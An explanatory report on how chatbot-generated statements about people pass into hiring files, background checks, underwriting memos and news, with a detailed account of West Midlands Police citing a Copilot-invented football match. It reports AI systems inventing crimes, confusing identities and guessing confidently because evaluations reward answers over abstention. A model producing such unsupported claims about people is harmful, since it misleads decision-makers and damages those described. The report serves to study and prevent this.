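# When chatbot statements about people become records used in decisions

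## How a chatbot answer becomes a record

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary prose. It uses a language model, which is software that learns from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which, and writes new text accordingly. People ask chatbots about other people and use some of the answers in documents. A recruiter can paste an answer into an applicant's file, an underwriter (who assesses risk for an insurer or lender) can use one in a memo, and a reporter can base a paragraph on one. A colleague who opens the file months later finds a plain statement about a person, with nothing to show that a machine wrote it and nobody checked it.

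A generated claim is a statement about a person that a language model wrote, whether true or false. A record is a stored entry that others consult later as information about a person. The words on the recruiter's screen become a record once they are in the applicant's file. A decision pipeline is the set of people and systems that information passes through on its way to a decision. A generated claim moves through this pipeline in six steps.

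1. Generation: a model writes a claim about a person.
2. Copying: someone moves the claim, whole or shortened, into a note, an email or a draft.
3. Storage: a system keeps it, often in a form with fixed fields.
4. Reuse: other people or programs take it from the store and put it into summaries, reports and further files.
5. Decision: someone acts on it. A decision against the person, such as refusing a job, a loan or an insurance policy, is an adverse action.
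6. Correction: someone finds an error, and the fix reaches every copy, or some, or none.

Ordinary office shorthand alone can turn even a careful, accurate answer into a misleading record by the third step.

### Why a fluent answer can be false

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples involving Adam Kalai, an OpenAI researcher. DeepSeek-V3 was asked for his birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and gave three different wrong dates. Three popular chatbots, none of them searching the web, each gave a different wrong title for his doctoral dissertation.

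The explanation is partly statistical. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare writing a statement with an easier job, sorting given statements into valid and erroneous. A model's own probabilities can do the sorting, since a good model should rate false statements as unlikely. Mistakes in sorting therefore set a floor under mistakes in writing:

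err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the error rate in the sorting task ("is it valid?"). |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid to erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training text. For birthdays, the last two terms are small because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The sorting error is large because the date can't be inferred from a name. In a simplified setting, this gives a rule of thumb that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should make few errors on capitals of countries, which appear often.

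Facts about most job applicants are more like the birthday than the capital city. Their past employers and minor disputes appear on a page or two, if at all. The bound applies to a model that has completed only its first stage of training. Developers then do a good deal to reduce errors, including letting the model search the web, so the bound doesn't estimate how often a current chatbot makes errors about applicants.

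The way models are scored hinders that later work. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always answers will outscore one that abstains when it is unlikely to be right. Kalai and colleagues point out that on a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly everything and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors. Developers who use such scores to choose between models will tend to keep the ones that guess.

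Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes one way a model can produce false statements about people who are only slightly known. Researchers examined an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found a circuit that makes it refuse to answer by default. A second feature, which activates on familiar names, switches the refusal off. This can happen even when the model has no information about the person beyond the name, and the model then generates plausible details. When the researchers forced the second feature on, the model stated quite consistently that Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, plays chess. Their method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so this may not be the main way models produce false biographies.

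In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review with contributions from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge that hallucinations have generally become less likely in newer systems, and that search and other tools reduce them without eliminating them. They also report that even leading models still give confident wrong answers at significant rates. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a study of which names models recognise, found that one group of models often answered "unknown", while another always supplied a confident biography, sometimes of the wrong person.

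### Four kinds of error

It helps to sort false statements about people by what a checker would find on going to look.

When a chatbot invents a claim about someone, there is no source to find. Fortune (2025) reported that when Arve Hjalmar Holmen, of Trondheim in Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was, it invented a story in which a court had sentenced him to 21 years for murdering two of his sons. noyb (2025), a privacy organisation in Vienna, filed a complaint for him with the Norwegian data protection authority. The evidence is thinner than the publicity suggests. noyb released a screenshot without the rest of the conversation, in which Holmen had earlier asked about his brother. The Decoder, a technology news site, could not reproduce the answer with ChatGPT or four other chatbots.

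Mistaken identity is harder to catch because a checker will find true facts, but the chatbot has attached them to the wrong person, often someone with a similar name. Heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* recalls a case in which the chatbot confused a longtime court reporter with the cases the journalist had covered, and presented the journalist as a criminal. Anyone who searched for the crimes would have found real ones, with the journalist's name on the page.

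A claim overstates certainty when its source exists and concerns the right person but supports only a weaker claim. For example, an allegation becomes a finding, or "may have" becomes "did". Hedges, which are words such as "may" and "reportedly" that mark a claim as uncertain or second-hand, are easy to lose when someone shortens a text. Language models lose them too, and *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) reports experiments on this.

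A statement that was once true but is now out of date will pass every check except a check of its date. For example, "is under investigation" may have been right in March but wrong by June, when the investigators closed the matter. The error may come from old text in the model's training data, but it can also arise later, with no fault in the model, when a system stores a statement without the date that came with it.

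The wording of a false claim about a person seldom shows whether the system invented it or confused that person with someone else. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac sued Google over an AI-generated search summary that, he said, falsely described him as a convicted sex offender. He ended the suit in July 2026, according to *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Powless, 2026). Such a summary would read the same with either error. The difference matters to anyone checking the claim, because a search can expose invented convictions, but if the convictions belong to another man, it may find his record and seem to confirm the claim.

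### Provenance, and how a claim gains standing

A claim's provenance is where it came from and what has been done to it since. A note marked "from a chatbot, 3 March, shortened by me, not checked" includes its provenance. Provenance loss occurs when that information disappears but the claim remains.

Kwon (2026), in *FACTWASH*, gives the example of a software assistant that keeps a memory of past conversations. Someone tells the assistant, "someone said Alice was promoted this morning." The memory stores this as "Alice was elevated to administrator status on August 3, 2026." A later step in the program consults the memory and grants Alice access she never had. Kwon argues that a test of factual accuracy could pass the stored sentence because it keeps the claim and omits only that it was hearsay. (The stored sentence also replaces "promoted" with the more specific "administrator", so the missing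 hearsay is not the only change.) In the shared project files that *Beyond Memory* (2026) examined, software agents similarly filed projections as though they were measurements, and later readers could not tell them apart.

Error laundering is the process by which an unsupported claim comes to look like a checked fact as it passes through further documents, systems or people. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) gave models several web pages about an invented place, Veramoor, all stating that it was founded in 1204. Every page led back to one anonymous forum post whose writer admitted to guessing. GPT-4o-mini called the date "widely documented", while Claude Opus traced it to the guess. The pages had no independent source, meaning one that had established the fact for itself rather than copying it from another source in the file. The models could have followed the links between the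 pages, so laundering can happen even when a claim's provenance is visible.

People also tend to follow a machine's output without checking it, or to miss what the machine did not flag, which is known as automation bias. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with suggestions from an AI system, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they held a more favourable view of AI. An office worker with forty files to process is in a similar position, although a labelling task has none of the consequences of a hiring decision.

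### An invented applicant

Suppose Helen Marsh applies for a finance post at a housing association. She has never been involved in an expenses inquiry, but a different Helen Marsh, in another county, was once a witness at one.

A recruiter asks a chatbot whether there is anything to know about an applicant. The chatbot writes two approving paragraphs, then adds that she was "reportedly linked to" an expenses inquiry at a county council. It has confused her with another woman, and the vague language makes the error worse. "Reportedly" implies a report, but the chatbot does not cite one, and it leaves out the other woman's job and address, which would have settled the matter.

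The recruiter's note reads "expenses inquiry". It omits the hedge and the words "linked to", which could have covered a witness, an auditor or the person who raised the alarm. It also doesn't mention the chatbot, so a colleague would reasonably suppose that the recruiter had seen a newspaper article or spoken to a referee. The note is hard to call false because it is a bare phrase that contains no explicit claim.

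Next, someone in the personnel department tidies the file. The applicant system has an "integrity flag" field that takes "yes" or "no", and "yes" seems to fit the note. Nobody who opens that field can tell that it concerns expenses, or a council, or anything else they could look up. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) describes how organisations usually keep the material that went into a decision and the outcome, but less often the step between, so later readers take status words too broadly and read "accepted" as "true". Here "yes" meant that somebody ought to ask about the claim, but it will look like the result of an investigation. A verification status field, stating whether anyone had checked the claim, who did so and against what, would have made it possible to record that nobody had checked it yet.

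Each reuse creates another copy of the flag. A summarising tool drafts a page for the interview panel with the line "integrity concern identified during screening", the hiring manager repeats it in an email, and the recruitment agency copies the flag into its own database. All three documents now contain the same claim, but a reader can no longer tell that it comes from a single sentence written by a chatbot.

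Keeping "reportedly" in the note might not have prevented this. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) had four language models write articles over several rounds from a mix of true and false accounts. When the models were given their own earlier articles as material, the complete false claim appeared more often in the final round, even though fewer articles endorsed it. An article that attributes a false claim to someone else still contains all the details for the next writer to repeat. The effect varied between facts and between models, and Liu tested language models rather than people, so an interview panel might behave differently.

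The panel finds Marsh and another candidate almost equal, and picks the other. The letter to Marsh mentions a strong field. The reason is now lost too, because nothing in the file links the refusal to the flag, and Marsh has no cause to ask about it.

A year later she requests her file, sees the flag and disputes it. The housing association changes "yes" to "no". The agency's copy and the hiring manager's email stay the same because nobody kept a list of where the flag had gone. Complaining to the chatbot's maker would not correct those copies, and might not fully correct the chatbot. According to heise online, when noyb complained in 2024 about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI answered that it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts. Telling a company that a claim is false may also not stop its system from repeating it. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against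 Google* (2026) reports an unproven allegation by James Keene, an author, that Google's search summaries kept making false claims about him long after he had told the company they were wrong.

The error was easiest to stop early, while the phrase "reportedly linked to" was still on the screen. The recruiter could have asked which report it meant and looked for it. By the third step, the wording no longer mentioned a report.

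### Which steps the evidence can observe

No single kind of evidence routinely covers all six steps for a claim like the one about Marsh. A documented case can in principle, but only if everyone who handled the claim kept what they wrote, and such cases become known because something went wrong.

| Kind of evidence | Steps it can observe | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of use | Copying, and decision so far as respondents admit to it | Whether the claims were true |
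| Documented cases | Any step that left a trace | How common such cases are |
| Accuracy tests and official evaluations | Generation | What anyone did with the answer |
| Experiments on models | Storage and reuse, where software does the rewriting | What people in a real office would have kept or queried |
| Experiments on people | Copying and decision, where a person could check a claim | Errors that build up over months and across organisations |
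| Court files | Generation, decision and correction, as the parties describe them | Errors that nobody discovered or could afford to sue over |

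## Where generated statements enter hiring, background checks, underwriting and newsrooms

The recruiter in the invented example typed a name into a chatbot and copied part of the answer. Employers, lenders and publishers also buy software with a built-in language model, and some of it saves generated text directly to the file, so nobody has to decide that the text is worth keeping.

### Hiring

Many employers keep applications in an applicant tracking system, a database with a page for each applicant. A recruiter can ask the system to summarise a résumé. The software sends the model the résumé, the job advertisement and some instructions from the vendor, and the model returns a paragraph or a list of qualifications. The system saves this on the applicant's page, where the hiring manager may read it before the résumé, or instead of it. Errors are fairly easy to check because the résumé is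 on the same page. A summary might change "helped prepare the budget" to "managed the budget", which helps the applicant at first but may hurt her later if an interviewer asks about it and decides that she exaggerated. Interview summaries work in much the same way, but the model receives a transcript, and anyone checking a doubtful line has to find the place in a recording.

A web look-up, like the one on Helen Marsh, has no such source to check against. The chatbot receives only a name, perhaps with a town or an employer, and the recruiter saves part of its answer in a notes field or an email. The next reader can't use the résumé to check a claim about a lawsuit or a political post, and would have to repeat the search. Some recruiting tools do this in bulk by scanning the public profiles of people who never applied, so an employer may hold descriptions of people who have never heard of it.

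A match score rates how well an applicant fits a job. The software extracts qualifications from the application, compares them with the job's requirements and saves a score or rank beside the applicant's name. Older statistical programs produce many of these scores, but a score can also depend on a claim generated by a language model. If the model reads "2019–24" as one year of experience, the score falls and nothing on the screen explains why. A recruiter then sorts the list and may open only the top fifty applications. In a University of Washington experiment reported by HR Dive, participants largely followed biased recommendations of this kind.

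The best survey of these uses comes from SHRM, a professional body for human resources (HR) staff. Companies that sell products to employers or job seekers paid for the other surveys. Hirevue, which published the *2026 AI in Hiring Report* (2026), makes hiring software, and Resume Genius sells a résumé builder. HR Dive reported a survey by Greenhouse, a hiring platform. Law and the Workplace's *Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks* (2025) reported a survey commissioned by ResumeBuilder, a careers site.

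| Survey | Who answered | Who paid | Main figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHRM, December 2025 | HR professionals: 1,908 in the text, 1,722 in the methodology | Professional body | 39% have AI in their HR function, 27% in recruiting |
| Resume Genius, June 2026 | US hiring managers and hiring team members: 1,500 in the text, a target of 1,000 in the methodology | Vendor | 58% use AI to screen résumés, 44% to match applicants to jobs |
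| Hirevue, 2026 | More than 3,100 hiring managers worldwide | Vendor | 77% of HR teams use AI weekly or daily; 41% trust it |
| Greenhouse, November 2025 | 665 US recruiters and hiring managers | Vendor | More than half of recruiters leave most screening to AI or a tracking system |
| ResumeBuilder, 2025 | 1,342 managers | Vendor | About 60% rely on AI for decisions about their own staff |

Most of these figures cover far more than statements about people. From over 250 reported uses of AI, SHRM drew up a list of 138 tasks and asked how common each was. The most common recruiting task is writing job descriptions, at 20% of HR professionals, and these contain no claims about anyone. Ranking applicants is at 16%, finding people who never applied at 12%, match scores at 11% and interview summaries at 7%. These are much lower than the vendors' figures, but SHRM's sample includes people whose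 organisations have no AI in HR, and Resume Genius asked about "screening", a looser term than ranking. Greenhouse's question also counted tracking systems, which can filter applications by keyword without a language model.

Another 8% of HR professionals use AI to merge duplicate candidate records. SHRM's respondents rated this a low risk, and SHRM notes that employers can require a person to review the result. But if the software merges the records of two people with the same name, a model's accurate summary of one becomes a false statement about the other.

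Neither SHRM's nor Resume Genius's list of recruiting tasks includes asking a chatbot about a named applicant, so it is unknown how often recruiters do what the one in the example did. The nearest evidence is ResumeBuilder's survey, which asked managers about their direct reports. CBS News' *AI could determine whether you get hired or fired* mentions ChatGPT among the tools those managers use, and Law and the Workplace reports that 20% let AI make decisions without human input "all of the time" or "often". But a manager who knows someone is more likely to notice a false claim than a recruiter reading about a stranger.

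The surveys also suggest who could object. In Resume Genius's survey, 20% said their organisation does not tell candidates about its use of AI, and only 35% said it always does. UNLEASH's *Greenhouse* reports that among managers who leave screening to software, a quarter have little or no confidence in it and 8% do not know what it prioritises.

### One vendor's output at many employers

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues followed the same applicants across many employers. The researchers, at Stanford and two other universities, obtained data from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants for large firms. The data cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information from the paper but could not veto the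 research.

The study examines recommendations, not chatbot prose. Applicants played online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the role played from how random people in its database played. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 became "recommend". Bommasani and colleagues count "do not recommend" as a rejection. They could not see employers' final decisions, but because positions received an average of 2,404 applications, they think it unlikely that anyone looked at applicants who were not recommended.

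Their measure of repeated rejection compares two rates. The observed rate is the share of people with k applications who received no recommendation at all. The baseline is the rate that would occur if each position decided independently. For one applicant it is

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

where s₁ is the share of applicants recommended for the first position, and so on. The researchers average this over everyone with k applications.

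Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average. If every position had that rejection rate and the decisions were independent, about 3% of people would be rejected from all four. This estimate is rough because the real baseline uses each position's own rate, but the observed rate was above the real baseline for every number of applications. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and 4% of them, about 20 people, were rejected from all ten. The measure does not cover the 84% of applicants who applied once.

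Forty-two models served more than one employer, so anyone who applied to two employers that shared a model got the same score from both, though few applicants did this. More often, different models used the same data, because pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for any application within 330 days. Models that weigh the same results in similar ways will tend to reject the same people.

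Bommasani and colleagues applied their measure to an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Employers ignored every application from 28.9% of the invented applicants who had four applications, in line with the 33.3% expected from the baseline. The comparison with real applicants is limited because the experiment's designers made the résumés about equally appealing. None of the invented applicants was a poor candidate everywhere, whereas some real applicants may be. Bommasani and colleagues had no outside measure of applicants' quality and acknowledge that this affects the finding.

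The researchers tested whether some people would fail with every model. Pymetrics ran a random sample of applicants through 495 models, and among the 939 with usable results, even the least favoured person got 52 recommendations. But nobody applies to every job. When the researchers simulated people applying more widely, but only to jobs that had applicants in common with the jobs they had chosen, it took 25 applications to bring the rate of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

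The study also found racial disparities that disappear when all positions are pooled. At 10.6% of positions, the models recommended Black applicants significantly less often than the most favoured group, at under four-fifths of its rate, the threshold US regulators use. Those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. The researchers' own summary for general readers, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), gives this figure, rounded to 26%, as the share of Black applicants who applied to such positions. In the paper, that share is 30.7%.

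In the study, one stored set of results about a person reached many employers, and each could mistake the outcome for a fresh assessment. A vendor that reused a generated summary or match score across clients would create the same dependence, and if the summary were false, every client would have the same false statement. Employers who each asked a chatbot separately might get different answers, since a model can answer the same question in several ways, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for Kalai's birthday. The pymetrics data can't show how many vendors reuse generated text across clients.

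### Background checks

An employer usually orders a background check from a screening company and sends it the applicant's name, date of birth and past addresses. Software searches court databases for records that might belong to the applicant and scores how closely each one matches. Suppose 200 adults share the applicant's name, with birth years spread evenly over 50 years. About four of them will match a search on name and year of birth. A search on the full date will seldom match anyone but the applicant, but public court files often leave the full date out, so the software has to rely on addresses and middle initials. Even without a language model, this process can attach a stranger's conviction to an applicant.

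The company is more likely to use a model at the next step, when it classifies the records it has found. Courts record charges and outcomes in local codes and abbreviations, but an employer wants to know whether there was a conviction and how serious it was. The model receives the court's entry and returns a category, perhaps with a sentence of explanation. For instance, "nolle pros." means that the prosecutor dropped the charge, so a model that files it under "guilty" has produced a false statement based on a genuine court record. An accurate category can also become outdated if a court later seals the record or overturns the conviction.

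Social media screening also involves interpreting what people write. The screening company looks for accounts that seem to belong to the applicant, and a model labels some of the posts as threats, drug use or whatever else the employer has asked about. The account may belong to someone else, and even if it is the applicant's, the model may have labelled a song lyric as a threat. The employer can see that mistake only if the report includes the post as well as the label.

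The screening company keeps the full report and often sends a short status, such as "review needed", to the employer's tracking system. A recruiter sees that first and has to open another document to learn that the status refers to a dropped charge from 2011.

There is little public evidence on how much of this work language models do. In Resume Genius's vendor survey, 35% of hiring managers said they use AI for "background checks and verification", which could range from confirming a degree to searching for convictions. SHRM's *AI in Recruiting* (2026) advertises a webinar that covers "AI-powered background checks", so someone is promoting such products to HR departments, but the advertisement is not evidence of how many departments have bought one.

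The fullest account of the problem is Daniel Cohen's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law. What Employers Must Know* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). Cohen is a lawyer with an interest in the issue, since his firm represents consumers in disputes over background checks. He says more than 95% of US employers run these checks before hiring and a growing share rely on automated systems, though he gives no figure for that share. The article describes platforms that combine employment history, online profiles and public records from third parties into match scores or flags. Such a score is partly a background check, although the recruiter may not think of it as one. The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold*, a pending case, make a similar argument, and the company denies their allegations.

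Cohen lists stale information and mixed files, a form of mistaken identity, among the common errors. Cohen argues that a tidy score makes these errors harder for an employer to notice. That is plausible, since a score of 62 contains no name, date or court that a recruiter could check. But the article gives no error rate, and a lawyer who sues over bad reports will see many such reports even if they are uncommon.

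### Underwriting

Lenders write credit memos, which set out the case for and against a loan. An analyst preparing one for a small business can give a model the accounts, the application, credit reports and some web results, and ask for a draft. The draft may include a section on the owner that covers earlier companies, unpaid debts and lawsuits. The lender saves the memo in the loan file, and a credit officer or committee reads it. When the loan comes up for review a year later, another analyst may start from the old memo. If the paragraph on the owner came from web results that the memo does not cite, that analyst can't easily tell it from the paragraphs based on audited accounts.

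An insurer's file contains more private material. For a life insurance policy, the model may receive an application form and hundreds of pages of medical records, and return a two-page history. The underwriter uses this history to set a price or refuse cover. The model could attribute a father's heart disease to the applicant, or report a doctor's "rule out diabetes", which is a reason for a test, as a diagnosis. The history stays in the policy file, where a claims handler may read it years later, after the applicant has died.

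Banks and insurers also search, partly to meet rules against money laundering, for adverse news, meaning reports that link a customer to fraud, corruption or other crime. The software collects articles using the customer's name and usually a date of birth and country. A model can then classify which articles concern the customer and summarise them. News stories tend to give an age and a town instead of a date of birth, so the model has to match people on those details. An analyst accepts or rejects the match, and the system stores the outcome. If the match was accepted, it is already on file at the next periodic review, and a new analyst has to find a reason to reopen it.

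Public evidence is thinnest for underwriting, where independent measurements are scarce. Software companies describe products for all of this work, but their descriptions don't show how many lenders or insurers use the products or whether anyone compares the summaries with the documents. General counts of "AI in underwriting" would not help much, because they could include the statistical scoring that lenders and insurers used long before chatbots. Such scoring can set a price without generating any written statement about a person. A useful survey would ask underwriters how many of their memos contain generated statements about a named person, and how often they open the source.

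### Newsrooms

Journalists publish what they write about people, so their errors can spread further. There are also better surveys of journalists. A reporter starting a story may ask a chatbot for the background of a council leader or a company director, then save the short biography it returns in a document of research notes, alongside material from interviews and official records. The next person to read the notes is often the same reporter a week later, who may no longer remember where each line came from. A colleague who takes over the story is even less likely to know.

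For quotations, the model transcribes a recording. If the transcript omits a "not", the quote reverses what the speaker said, and readers will take the words in quotation marks as exact. The risk is greater when a reporter asks for the best quotes from a long interview, because the model may combine two remarks into one sentence that nobody said. Checking a quote requires the recording, which the newsroom may have deleted or left on one reporter's phone.

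A model can also draft part of an article from notes, a press release or a court document. The draft goes into the publisher's editing system, where an editor reads it for sense, length and legal risk. The editor can ask a reporter how they know a fact in a paragraph, but if a model wrote the paragraph, the reporter may know no more than the editor about where the fact came from.

The most reliable figures are from the UK. The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* reports a survey of 1,004 journalists, broadly representative of the profession, conducted from August to November 2024. It found that 56% used AI in their work at least once a week, 27% less often, and 16% never. According to the report, some earlier surveys had mostly reached early adopters or had mixed current use with plans.

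Journalists' most common monthly uses of AI were transcription (49%), translation (33%) and copy-editing (30%). AlphaGalileo's *With reservations* reports that more than a fifth used it at least monthly for story research, and 16% to generate parts of articles. It describes research and drafting as the more substantive tasks, which they are for most purposes, but transcription may produce more statements attributed to people, even though journalists are most likely to regard it as clerical. An interview transcript almost always records what a named person said, whereas story research may concern a planning rule or the history of a bridge.

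That survey is now two years old, and the newer ones come from vendors. Cision, which sells services to public relations firms, surveyed nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets (Abramo, 2026, *Journalists using AI to save time but don’t want AI-generated pitches*). Radio & Television Business Report's *Shrinking Newsrooms Push Journalists Deeper Into AI Adoption* reports that the share who use no AI tools fell from 33% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, and that 43% cited research and fact-checking as a use. In Australia, the media company Medianet found that 54% of journalists use generative AI, up from 37% in 2024, and that 45% cited background research as a use.

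These figures don't show that the use of AI for research has doubled since the UK survey, because the countries and samples differ and Cision combined research with fact-checking. Combining the two also obscures whether reporters ask a chatbot for facts about someone, which adds generated claims to their notes, or use it to find the original court judgment, which may remove such claims.

A published article goes into the newspaper's archive, where reporters look for background for later stories. Recruiters' chatbots find it on the web, and adverse news software collects it for banks. The claim now has a newspaper's name on it, so a reader would reasonably assume a journalist had checked it. If the newspaper corrects the article, a bank that saved the old text will keep the error until it fetches the page again.

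## Documented cases traced from output to decision

An applicant like Helen Marsh would struggle to find out how "yes" got into her file. When West Midlands Police recommended banning an Israeli club's supporters from a football match in Birmingham, the ban caused a national controversy, and inspectors and MPs could demand the documents. They found that a police report included a match that never took place, and that this error came from a chatbot search. A Canadian musician's case is closer to Marsh's because it concerns one named person, but it is much less well documented.

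### West Midlands Police and the invented match

Aston Villa were due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv at Villa Park on 6 November 2025. Birmingham City Council had convened a safety advisory group, in which police, council officers and others advise on safety at an event. According to Hansard's *Wednesday 14th January 2026* (2026), the official record of Parliament, the Home Secretary told MPs that the council made its decision on the group's advice, and that the group had acted on a police recommendation.

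The police made claims about a crowd rather than a named individual, so a supporter who couldn't get a ticket had no personal entry to dispute. But the case still shows how chatbot text can reach an official file and stay there.

The most exact account is a letter to the Home Secretary from Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary (Cooke 2026, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*). His staff had about 200 documents, 20 interviews and recordings of the safety advisory group's first two meetings. He called his views preliminary.

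On 1 October, a West Midlands officer held a video call with Dutch police commanders about the disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Nobody recorded the call. The officer took notes by hand, wrote them up in an email and disposed of the originals. Accounts of the call differ, and the inspectors could not establish exactly what the Dutch commanders had said. Part of the source record was therefore already lost before the point at which Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, first appears in the published account.

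On 7 October the silver commander, who plans an operation under a gold commander in overall charge, briefed the group orally. Cooke found this briefing materially accurate, though another officer gave the wrong number of burning flags. The group's chair then asked the police for a clearer rationale, and the gold commander replied on 10 October with a letter containing several inaccurate statements. A second oral briefing did not repeat those statements. After that briefing, the group advised Aston Villa on 16 October to give the visiting supporters no tickets.

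Ministers and others criticised the ban, and the chair asked the police to set out their information and intelligence in writing for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue" by the group. The silver commander's report went before the group on 24 October. It listed a match against West Ham United on 9 November 2023 as Maccabi's most recent in the UK, but no such match took place. One police interviewee told the inspectors that the statement came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

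The group first advised the ban eight days before it received the report with the invented match. The match may have helped keep the ban in place, since the group was supposed to be reconsidering the ban from the start, but no published document shows that any member relied on the match.

### How the report escaped checking

West Midlands Police had an intelligence structure whose functions included validating such material. Cooke found that some of the information in the report had not passed through it, and that the intelligence bronze commander, who was responsible for intelligence in the operation, did not help prepare the report. The force therefore relied on material it had not properly validated. A reader outside the force would have had no reason to suspect this, because the report had a senior officer's authority and the chair had asked for something robust.

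The invented match was one of eight errors Cooke listed. The last column below groups them by the kind of error a checker would find.

| What the report stated | What the inspectors found | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in the UK against West Ham, in November 2023 | No such match | Invention |
| Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave 1,200, and said they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris | Possibly a figure from another event |
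| More than 200 travelling fans had links to the Israeli military | The force had run several sources together and stated the result as fact | Overstated certainty |
| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Some fans targeted individuals, not residential communities | Overstatement |
| Those fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police mentioned one flag; official reports record three incidents involving flags | Overstatement |
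| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentions one alleged assault on one driver | Overstatement |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Someone, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw a Maccabi supporter into a canal | Roles reversed |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss | Overstatement |

All seven errors about Amsterdam made the disorder, or the Maccabi supporters' part in it, look worse. Cooke attributed this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes. He found no evidence that antisemitism played a part. An officer who already thinks the visitors are dangerous has little reason to question a claim that they threw people into a river, whether it comes from a chatbot or a colleague.

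Cooke attributed only the West Ham match to AI. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by MPs published on 22 February, says the committee had seen confidential evidence that some of the main claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. The committee also understood that an AI search had supplied some of the information in the letter of 10 October. The report does not list these claims, but it cites an exchange in which MPs had asked about targeted communities, links to the military and people in the river, so one or more of those are likely candidates.

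The letter of 10 October came six days before the group's advice. If the committee is right, material from Copilot therefore reached the chair in time to influence that advice, although the invented match did not. Cooke also thought that the inaccuracies would have been in the commanders' minds when they decided on their recommendation, even though the commanders left them out of the briefing on 16 October.

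It is still impossible to say how much Copilot contributed. The police had high-confidence intelligence of tension in Birmingham, including a call for people to "arm themselves". Dutch police had also told them that they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again. The Dutch police confirmed this to the committee, but explained that they were referring to the disorder between both sides, not the visitors' behaviour alone. Neither Cooke nor the committee published the text of the Copilot query and answer, so outsiders cannot tell whether the software invented a claim about Amsterdam or repeated one from a web page.

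One figure changed, but no one has shown that Copilot was involved. The letter of 10 October put the Dutch deployment at 2,000 officers, which matched the force's own records. Two weeks later, the report put it at 5,000. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, later described the higher figure to MPs as a "professional assumption", but the report did not label it as one.

### From the report to the press and Parliament

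People outside the group soon read the report. One officer told the inspectors that the force had drawn its key media messages from it. Spokespeople then concentrated on the Maccabi supporters' behaviour and said little about the risk of protest or the danger to the supporters. The press release of 16 October cannot have drawn on a report written later, and Cooke gives no example of a spokesperson mentioning the West Ham match. His evidence supports only the claim that the force used an unvalidated document as a source for its public statements.

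The Sunday Times then obtained a leaked copy of the report and asked the Dutch police about it. They did not recognise some of its contents, and the newspaper published this on 23 November. Two days earlier, a month after the report, an assistant chief constable had written to the committee repeating the claim that 500 to 600 fans had deliberately targeted Muslim communities.

On 1 December, MPs asked Guildford about the West Ham match. He said it came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. He appeared again on 6 January with the operation's gold commander and the force's football lead, according to the witness list in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), and told MPs that the force did not use AI. According to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error behind decision to ban Maccabi Tel*, he explained that an officer had looked in football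 intelligence systems, found nothing, and "basically Googled" for earlier matches.

If the first half of that explanation is right, the officer already had some evidence that the match was never played, because a specialist database had no entry for it. The officer seems to have treated the empty result as missing information and looked for it elsewhere.

On 12 January, eighty days after the group received the report, Guildford wrote to the committee that the match had come from Copilot after all. He said he had learned this while the force was preparing material for the inspectors. The committee concluded that he had not intentionally misled it. Copilot's use was unauthorised, and nobody had told him about it before he gave evidence, though others in the force knew by 6 January. He had brought "a note" on the use of AI to that hearing and assured MPs that the force had "got to the bottom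 of" the matter. The denial was itself an unsupported claim backed by a document, and he passed it on to Parliament without finding out what it was based on.

Guildford retired that month. The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC, 2026), said it would continue to examine his actions and those of other officers. In August the IOPC announced that it was investigating five people's conduct. It alleges that one, a staff member, took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

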